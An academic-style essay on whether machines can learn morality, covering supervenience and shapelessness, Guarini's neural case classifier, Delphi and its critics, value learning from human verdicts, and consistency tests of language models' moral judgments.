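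If two identical descriptions in the training data have opposite labels, someone who accepts supervenience can infer that either a relevant feature is missing or one of the labels is wrong, but not which. Making the system consistent doesn't solve this problem. A program that always gives the same output for the same input will treat cases with matching descriptions alike, so it automatically satisfies something like ascriptive supervenience, even if the descriptions leave out a morally relevant fact.

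### Do wrong acts have anything in common?

Even a system given every relevant feature can learn to judge new cases only if some pattern connects them to old ones. Moral particularists, who deny that morality depends on general principles, often doubt that the natural facts contain such a pattern. Many hold that a consideration can count in favour of an act in one situation and against it in another. For example, the fact that a remark would be funny may be a reason to make it, a reason to keep quiet, or no reason either way.

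Some go further and say that the moral is shapeless, meaning that the things a moral term applies to share no pattern that can be stated in non-moral terms. The idea comes from John McDowell, who argued in 1981 that supervenience leaves this possibility open. Väyrynen, in *Shapelessness in Context*, quotes an example from Margaret Little. It can be cruel to kick a dog, to tease someone who is easily hurt or to leave a friend off a party's guest list by oversight, but it isn't cruel to inflict the pain of a spinal tap. Little thinks that nobody can say what the cruel acts have in common without using the concept of cruelty. Debbie Roberts adds that an outsider who did not engage with a community's evaluations could not learn to mimic its use of such a word. A machine that has only descriptive features seems to be in the same position as this outsider.

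Jackson, Pettit and Smith reply that if morality were shapeless, people could not have learned moral words either. We learn "wrong" from a limited number of examples and then apply it to new cases. They argue that the best explanation is that wrong acts share a pattern we have picked up, even if it is very complicated.

The pattern need not be a single common feature. Wittgenstein claimed that games have nothing in common except overlapping similarities. If the first and second games share feature F1, the second and third share F2, and the third and fourth share F3, then all four have the property of being F1 or F2 or F3. If right acts lacked even a pattern of this kind, people would be responding to what the three philosophers call "a mess", and it would be incredible that they used the word "right" so consistently.

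In *Shapelessness and predication supervenience*, Tsu (2012) defends shapelessness against this argument. One objection, from Jay Garfield, is that people could learn a pattern only if it were fairly short and clear, yet hardly anyone has even tried to state the pattern for "game". We may have learned patterns that we can't put into words, but Tsu says Jackson and his colleagues would then need to explain how we learn them.

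Tsu also describes ways to master a word without finding anything shared by all the things it applies to. In Eleanor Rosch's experiments, people identified robins as birds faster than they did penguins, which suggests that they had learned what typical birds are like. John Horty's work on reasoning suggests that people learn rules with exceptions. If we are told that Tweety is a bird, we infer that Tweety flies, but we withdraw the inference when we learn that Tweety is a penguin. McDowell thinks that competence with a moral word depends on sharing a way of life. Tsu's example is an elderly man who puts on colourful clothes and dances for his aged parents. A Chinese observer would recognise filial piety, while a foreigner might watch several such performances, notice what they had in common, and still not understand why they were pious.

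Tsu's last example is jade. People apply the word consistently to two minerals, jadeite and nephrite, even though they differ in structure and chemical composition. Jackson and his colleagues could reply that all jade has the property of being jadeite or nephrite. Tsu thinks this is too trivial to count, since killing and stealing also share the property of being killing or stealing.

A disjunctive pattern, such as jade being either jadeite or nephrite, may be too trivial for a philosopher looking for moral principles, but it is enough for a machine. A classifier that could recognise both minerals would identify every piece of jade. A machine can also learn typical features and rules with exceptions, though it may misjudge atypical cases. So most of Tsu's alternatives make machine learning look easier, because they explain how a learner could succeed without a single common pattern. McDowell's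 is the exception, because if moral competence depends on shared human responses, a description of the act alone may leave out what the learner needs. Those responses are natural facts too and could be added to the input, but the machine would then be learning partly about human responses.

Väyrynen questions the evidence for shapelessness. Its defenders start by observing that no description in other terms seems to capture moral words fully, so a list of past examples doesn't tell us how to apply them to new cases. But the same is true of many non-evaluative words. "Painful" is hard to explain without using the concept of pain, and philosophers have notoriously struggled even to define "horse" and "red". Biologists classify body parts by their structure and development, and the same part can sometimes develop normally after a gene has been disabled. If few words of any kind can be defined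 in independent terms, the difficulty of defining "cruel" does not show that morality is special. Väyrynen leaves open whether the shapelessness thesis is true, but finds no direct argument for it in the literature.

This is encouraging for machine learning, because programs learn to recognise horses in photographs without anyone first defining a horse. But a photograph usually contains what is needed to recognise a horse, whereas a short description of an act may omit the fact that makes it wrong.

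### Guarini's moral classifier

Jonathan Dancy, the best-known particularist, suggested that artificial neural networks might explain how people learn right from wrong without principles. Such networks are programs made of simple connected units, and training changes the strength of the connections. Marcello Guarini tested the suggestion by building networks that classify moral cases. His *Case Classification, Similarities, Spaces of Reasons, and Coherences* (2013) describes one called the Moral Case Classifier.

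In every case, either Jack or Jill kills the other or allows the other to die. Most cases also include at least one of six motives or eight consequences. "Jill kills Jack to make money" has the label −1 (impermissible). If Jill kills Jack in self-defence and to defend the innocent, and saves many innocent lives, the label is 1 (permissible).

The network receives a case one phrase at a time through eight input units. Its 24 hidden units combine each phrase with a copy of their own previous state, which another 24 units store as a kind of working memory. A single output unit gives the verdict. Guarini used 59 cases for training and 267 for testing. The network learned much better when it had to classify each case as the phrases came in, rather than only at the end. Some networks could learn the task only with this phrase-by-phrase classification.

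One group of cases resembled a thought experiment by Judith Thomson, in which someone wakes up connected to a violinist who will die if disconnected. The training set had four cases of allowing someone to die to be free of an imposed burden, labelled permissible, and four of killing for the same reason, labelled impermissible. The test set had 33 new cases of each type, and the network classified all 66 in line with the training labels. It also classified "Jack kills Jill" as impermissible, although every training case had included a motive or consequence. When Guarini replaced the action with a meaningless blank and kept only the freedom from a burden, the network classified the case as permissible.

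Guarini then examined the hidden units, whose values place each case at a point in a 24-dimensional space. Along the direction in which the cases varied most, permissible cases fell on one side and impermissible ones on the other. Killing, revenge and the suffering of many innocent people generally moved a case towards the impermissible side, while self-defence and relieving extreme suffering moved it the other way. One case of killing to escape an imposed burden received the verdict "impermissible" but was closer overall to the permissible cases, by a distance measure that accounts for each group's spread.

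Guarini concludes that the features made separate contributions that could outweigh one another. If killing to escape a burden counted only as an indivisible whole, it would be hard to explain why each part moved the network's judgments in a consistent direction. The network had no explicit principles, but its behaviour fits what philosophers call contributory standards, such as "killing counts against an act". In the weak version that Guarini uses, a feature always counts in the same direction, but its strength can vary with the context. The result counts against Dancy, who rejects contributory standards along with all other principles. Guarini had raised similar doubts in *Particularism, Analogy, and Moral Cognition*. A central idea in that paper is the "surveyable" standard, which is short and simple enough for people to use in their reasoning, unlike Jackson's endless list of descriptions.

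The experiment shows that a network can extend moral verdicts to new cases, but it is weaker evidence about whether morality itself has a pattern. The labels reflected a particular moral outlook, and if that outlook already weighed killing against self-defence, one would expect the network to reproduce that weighing. The inputs were not purely natural either. They included "innocent", one of the words Roberts used to argue that moral explanations may never end in non-moral facts, and calling a burden "imposed" may already settle part of the moral question. Whoever wrote the descriptions had therefore made some of the moral judgments before training began. Guarini calls the network a crude, "toy-like" approximation.

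### Could a machine find the relevant features itself?

In Guarini's experiments, a person decided which features to include. Railton (2020), in *Ethical Learning, Natural and Artificial*, argues that general learning methods could pick up ethically relevant features without anyone listing them first. His model is language learning. Programs can learn grammatical structure from large amounts of text without being programmed with the grammar, and infants learn a language with little explicit teaching. Railton thinks that children learn much of ethics in a similar way, by building models of the people around them to predict what they will do. By nine months, infants can recognise other people's goals. At three or four, children will resist an adult's order if they think it harmful or unfair, and will give that as their reason.

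Railton also draws on years of polls among students about runaway trolleys that will kill five people unless someone intervenes. About 80 per cent would divert the trolley onto a side track where it kills one person, but about 75 per cent say one should not push a large man off a footbridge to stop it. To test the popular explanation that people recoil from using physical force, Railton tried a case in which one beckons to a man at a distance, so that he steps in front of the trolley and stops it with his body. This requires no force, yet 60 to 70 per cent still say one should not do it. But 70 to 90 per cent approve of waving five people off the track in a case where a sixth person sees the gesture, steps onto the track and dies.

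The students' answers about trust follow the same division. Most would trust a roommate less for pushing or beckoning, but not for diverting the trolley or waving. Railton suggests that the students are asking what kind of person would do such a thing. If so, a system given only the number of deaths and the degree of physical force would lack a feature that affects people's verdicts, but a system with a good general model of human motives might infer it.

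Railton calls these polls only suggestive, since they were not controlled experiments. The comparison with children is also incomplete, because Railton says infants begin with curiosity and a readiness to trust and cooperate, and a machine might need something similar. Railton claims no expertise on how artificial ethical learning would work in practice. But the proposal addresses the problem of incomplete features, since a learner that models people and situations in general depends less on its designers' guesses about what matters.

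In *Meta-ethics and AI*, Lu (2026) asks whether "natural" would mean the same thing for an AI as it does for humans. For humans, Lu says, natural facts include brain activity, beliefs and social institutions. For an AI, the basic entities are data structures, algorithms and reward signals, so a property counts as natural only if it can be specified in those terms. Lu concludes that the class of natural properties is relative to the "species".

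This seems to confuse what a system is made of with what it can represent. The client's loss is part of the base for judging the embezzlement, whether the judge is made of neurons or silicon. McPherson's definition of the base does not mention the judge. Lu's question has more force when applied to learning. A machine may have no direct acquaintance with pain and may have to rely on associated words or behaviour. It may also differ from a person in which cases it treats as similar. Tsu points out that jadeite and nephrite are alike on one measure of similarity and unlike on another, and the same is true of acts. A person and a machine could agree on all three verdicts about the broken promises and still extend them differently to the other five cases.

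## Does learning people's moral verdicts teach a machine what is right?

A training label records what somebody judged about a case, and people can judge wrongly. If supervenience is true, there is a rightness function, which takes a complete natural description of an act and returns its moral status. Training labels are samples of a different function, the opinion function, which takes a description of the act and of the people judging it and returns their verdict. This function exists because a verdict is a natural fact about the person who gives it.

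Suppose researchers had collected a million moral verdicts in a slaveholding society and trained a system that predicted them perfectly.

| Act | What this society judges | Actual moral status |
|---|---|---|
| Buying a person at an auction | Acceptable | Wrong |
| Helping a slave escape | Wrong | Acceptable |
| Breaking a promise out of laziness | Wrong | Wrong |

The system would be right about promises and wrong about slavery, but the example is consistent with supervenience. Two slave auctions that match in every natural detail are equally wrong, and this society would judge them equally acceptable. More labels from the same people wouldn't help. A system that predicted the labels less accurately might even do better, because some of its errors would happen to be correct moral verdicts.

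Kim, Donaldson and Hooker (2018), in *Mimetic vs Anchored Value Alignment in Artificial Intelligence*, give a real example of a majority that was wrong. In 1838, legislators in Pennsylvania voted 77 to 45 to deny black men the right to vote.

### Delphi

In October 2021, researchers at the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington released Delphi, an online system that gave short moral verdicts on situations users typed in. According to *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2025), they started with a language model that already had extra training in common-sense questions and trained it further on their Commonsense Norm Bank, a collection of 1.7 million moral judgments. The judgments came mostly from white, educated crowdworkers in the United States.

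Delphi matched the crowdworkers' labels on 92.8 per cent of the judgments held back from training. GPT-4, which had no such training, matched 79.5 per cent. Delphi's verdicts also changed when added facts made a difference. It classed killing a bear as wrong, killing a bear to save a child as okay, and killing a bear to please a child as wrong. The researchers wrote 259 situations with varying amounts of context, and whenever the context shifted people's judgments, Delphi's predictions shifted in the same direction. This is good evidence that a machine can learn much of the opinion function from short descriptions.

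Some of Delphi's errors were failures to learn that function. According to the Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality*, an early version called it immoral to mash potatoes violently to feed one's children. Delphi also had trouble with unusual questions, such as whether genocide is acceptable if it creates jobs. Hardly any of the crowdworkers would have agreed with such verdicts.

Other failures may have come from the labels. Jiang and colleagues combined 38 human rights with 213 social groups to make about 8,000 statements, such as "poor people have the right to own property". Delphi disagreed with 1.3 per cent of them overall, but with about 6 per cent of those about groups defined by wealth or class. Changing "have the right" to "should have the right" reduced the overall figure to 0.2 per cent, so Delphi may partly have treated the original statements as descriptions of how the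 world is. If most of the crowdworkers shared a prejudice, Delphi would score higher for accuracy by reproducing it, so the score would not reveal the prejudice.

### The critics and the reply

Talat, Blix and colleagues (2022), in *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language*, argue that greater accuracy would not solve the problem. At best, they say, such a system reproduces what a poll of the same population would have found at the time. They contrast this with a contest to guess the weight of an ox, in which the average guess came very close. They think morality is different because it has no single answer that anyone can check.

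A moral realist would dispute that claim about morality but could still reject averaging people's verdicts. The errors in the guesses about the ox cancelled out because some guesses were too high and others too low. Defenders of slavery erred in the same direction, so averaging their verdicts does not remove the error.

Talat and colleagues also accused Delphi's makers of confusing descriptive ethics, which studies what people believe, with normative ethics, which asks what is right. A system that outputs "it's wrong" is passing judgment, whatever its makers intend. A pollster can report that most people condemn an act without condemning it, but the complaint is fair about Delphi's output because its answers left out "most people say".

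Jiang and colleagues called their approach descriptive, but their wording was not always careful. The preprint *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2021) says that Delphi predicts "the correct judgment" 92.8 per cent of the time. In the version published in 2025, the same figure is the rate at which Delphi matches the crowdworkers' labels, and the researchers say they don't necessarily endorse those labels.

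In the published version, the researchers also accept that a system trained only on people's verdicts will learn their prejudices. They appeal to the philosopher John Rawls, who proposed in 1951 to look for patterns in many people's moral judgments, and later added that principles of justice must sometimes overrule those judgments. To correct for prejudice, they first retrained Delphi on crowdsourced verdicts about questions it had got wrong, which reduced its rate of disagreement with the human rights statements from 1.3 to 0.7 per cent. This improved the sample, but the system was still learning opinions. They then built a hybrid that no longer relies on the crowd alone. It looks for the verdict that best fits both Delphi's predictions and ten rules from a moral theory, such as "do not kill".

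Jiang and Talat looked back on the dispute together in *On the Outcomes of Scientific Disagreements on Machine Morality* (2023). Jiang noted that averaging people's verdicts can make disagreement look like indifference. If one person condemns a lie told to protect a friend's feelings and another approves of it, the average is neutral, just as it is when nobody cares whether someone wears a blue shirt. By then, Jiang's group had developed Kaleido, a system that lists the values, rights and duties that count for or against an act.

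### Does value learning derive an "ought" from an "is"?

In *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles*, Kim, Donaldson and Hooker (2019) raise a more general objection to learning values by observation. They say no valid argument leads from purely non-moral premises to a moral conclusion. Just as "few people are honest" doesn't imply that dishonesty is ethical, "most annotators called this wrong" doesn't imply that it is wrong. Adding the premise that machines ought to reflect the values people display would make the argument valid, but Kim and colleagues reject that premise because most people cheat a little and whole societies have condoned slavery.

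In their alternative, moral principles come from reasoning, and observation supplies the facts needed to apply them. One principle is that you may act for certain reasons only if you can rationally believe that those reasons would still apply if everyone who had them did the same. Suppose someone steals a watch from an open display because they want it and can get away with it. If everybody did this, shops would lock up their watches and nobody could get away with stealing them, so the theft is wrong. A machine could learn from shopkeepers how they would react, but it would not learn the principle from them.

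People's opinions can matter in the same way. Pushing into moving traffic without waiting for a gap is dangerous where drivers consider it unacceptable, because nobody expects it, but where drivers do expect it, they make allowances for it. The machine can therefore treat opinion as one of the natural facts about the situation that affect what is right, rather than as a verdict to copy. The proposal's weakness is that its principles are themselves disputed. A utilitarian, for instance, would deny that an act has to pass the test about watches if it produces the most happiness.

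Spizzirri (2026), in *The Specification Trap*, extends the objection to methods developers use to train current language models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people choose between pairs of outputs, and training makes the model more likely to produce the kind they prefer. A person may choose an output because of a moral commitment, a whim or a misunderstanding, and the recorded choice looks the same in each case. In Constitutional AI, developers write principles in ordinary language, and the model criticises and revises its own outputs to fit them. Spizzirri argues that the model still learns only which revisions count as compliant. The objection is weaker here, because the written principles are moral premises of the sort Kim and colleagues ask for.

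Supervenience doesn't answer the objection. Even if the natural facts fix the moral facts, deducing the moral facts from them may still require a moral premise. But a learner may not need to deduce anything. A doctor can infer measles from a rash because the rash is reliable evidence, even though no description of a rash entails measles. Spizzirri grants that if moral realism is true, the problem becomes one of estimation, but asks how we would know that an estimate had tracked the moral facts rather than our own biases.

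Suppose 101 people judge an act independently, and each has a 60 per cent chance of being right. The majority will be right about 98 per cent of the time. If each person's chance is only 40 per cent, that figure falls to about 2 per cent. The vote will typically split about 60 to 40 in both cases, so the labels alone don't show which case we are in. Learning what is right from them also requires the premise that these people tend to be right about this kind of act, which is partly a moral premise.

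Frank and Klincewicz (2016), in *Metaethics in Context of Engineering Ethical and Moral Systems*, point out that we can check a machine's moral answers only against our other values, principles and judgments about cases. We have no independent test like the blood test a doctor can use to check a diagnosis. Kim and colleagues make a similar objection to training on the verdicts of professional ethicists. They argue that we could confirm the ethicists were reliable only if we already had valid principles, and then we might as well use the principles. This goes too far, because we may be sure of enough clear cases to tell who is reliable without having principles that settle the unclear ones. For example, we can trust most people's verdicts on gratuitous cruelty while distrusting slaveholders' verdicts on slavery, because they profited from it. A machine can therefore learn about right and wrong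 from people's verdicts if somebody makes a defensible moral assumption about which verdicts to trust.

### What would such a system have learned?

Frank and Klincewicz suggest that a moral AI might be like a microscope, detecting moral properties that people overlook, or like a weather-forecasting model, simulating how people form moral judgments, including their mistakes. Building the second kind is compatible with every metaethical view because it requires only facts about human psychology. Delphi's makers set out to build the second kind, but philosophers can disagree about whether a good enough simulation would also detect the moral properties that people overlook.

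A reductive naturalist can say that learning people's moral verdicts might teach a machine what is right. If wrongness is a natural property, a system that responds to that property in descriptions of acts is detecting wrongness itself. People's verdicts could help it find the property, much as the description "inventor of the zip" helps us find Judson. But the system would have to treat some verdicts as errors. If it matched slaveholders' verdicts perfectly, it would have learned their prejudices along with whatever they got right.

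A non-naturalist would say the system detects only natural properties that accompany wrongness. If strong supervenience is true, some natural property, however complicated, accompanies wrongness in every possible case, so the system could in principle be completely reliable, but on this view it still would not have grasped what wrongness is. A non-naturalist who thinks people know basic moral truths by reflection could regard the labels as second-hand reports of that knowledge.

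An expressivist would say the system has learned to predict attitudes. Whether it also makes moral judgments depends on whether it has attitudes or plans of its own. Frank and Klincewicz discuss a related view, internalism, which holds that a genuine moral judgment brings some motivation to act on it. Internalists often say that psychopaths, who can tell right from wrong but don't care, make moral judgments only in an "inverted commas" sense, and they could say the same of a classifier.

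Frank and Klincewicz think an antirealist must find the microscope completely misguided, because there are no moral properties in the world to detect. But a quasi-realist like Blackburn can still call the system mistaken. We judge the slave auction by the attitudes we actually have, so we reject the verdict of a system that approves of it. The distinction between what is right and what people think is right therefore doesn't depend on moral realism.

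### Testing for consistency

People who disagree about moral theory can still accept ascriptive supervenience, the rule against giving different verdicts on cases one believes to be alike. Researchers can therefore give a model the same case twice, changing only irrelevant wording, and see whether its verdict changes.

Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, tested ten Claude, GPT and Gemini models on 20 moral dilemmas in 1.35 million trials. The story in each dilemma stayed the same, but some questions asked whether the model approved of an action and others asked whether it opposed the action. Huang followed up on a 2025 finding by Cheung, Maier and Lieder that language models often give the same answer to both questions and are far more sensitive to the framing than people are.

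Let p₊ be the probability that a model answers "yes" when asked if it approves, and p₋ the probability that it answers "no" when asked if it opposes. Both answers favour the action. Huang separates the model's view of the action from its bias towards a word:

stance = p₊ + p₋ − 1

bias = p₊ − p₋

If p₊ is 0.3 and p₋ is 0.9, the stance is 0.2, slightly in favour of the action, and the bias is −0.6, a strong pull towards "no".

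With extended reasoning switched off, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had an average bias of −0.91 when "yes" came before "no", so it answered "no" to almost everything. Huang attributes −0.70 of this to the word itself and −0.21 to a preference for the last option. Someone neutral about an action might honestly deny both approving and opposing it, but neutrality wouldn't explain why the order matters. GPT-5.6-Luna, also without reasoning, seemed almost unbiased at −0.08. But when Huang replaced "yes" and "no" with neutral letters, the model favoured whichever letter stood for the affirmative answer, with a bias of 0.42. Huang tested the ten models in 23 configurations and found at least one bias of this kind in each.

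These biases don't show that the models lack stable moral views. When Huang also asked them to rate actions on numerical scales, the ratings varied much less across equivalent wordings. The decisions the models stated in free text agreed well with these ratings (median correlation 0.87). Some of the inconsistency therefore comes from forcing a one-word answer.

Lee, Song and colleagues (2026), in *OMIT the Action*, tested whether models prefer inaction regardless of its outcome. They had a language model write two versions of dilemmas from an existing collection, and kept 218 pairs on which AI personas representing different ethical theories disagreed. In their main example, which involves a badly injured deer, one version has a friend waiting for your instruction to kill the deer and end its suffering, while in the other the friend will kill it unless you intervene.

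| Tell the friend to kill it? | Stop the friend? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | The deer dies in both versions |
| No | Yes | The deer goes on suffering in both versions |
| No | No | The deer dies only if the friend was already going to kill it |
| Yes | Yes | The deer dies only if the friend was waiting for an instruction |

Lee and colleagues count answering "no" to both questions in a pair as omission bias. Among eight models, most of them small or older, the rate ranged from 6 per cent for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 55 per cent for Gemma 3 12B. Gemini 2.0 Flash was still inconsistent, answering "yes" to both questions in 23 per cent of pairs. The most consistent model, Llama 3.1 70B, favoured the same outcome in 84 per cent of pairs.

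However, the two versions differ in more than wording, because in one you would start the killing and in the other you would let it go ahead. Many philosophers think this difference matters morally, so they could answer "no" to both on principle. Answering this way violates ascriptive supervenience only if someone believes the cases are alike in every base respect. Huang's test avoids this problem because the story stays the same.

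When a model fails a test like Huang's, we can sometimes tell that it has made a mistake without knowing which verdict is correct. If it calls the same act acceptable under one wording and unacceptable under another, at least one of the two verdicts is mistaken. A model that did this on 40 out of 100 pairs would have given at least 40 mistaken verdicts out of 200. But a model can pass the test and still be wrong every time, as the system trained on slaveholders' verdicts would be if it approved of the auction under every wording.
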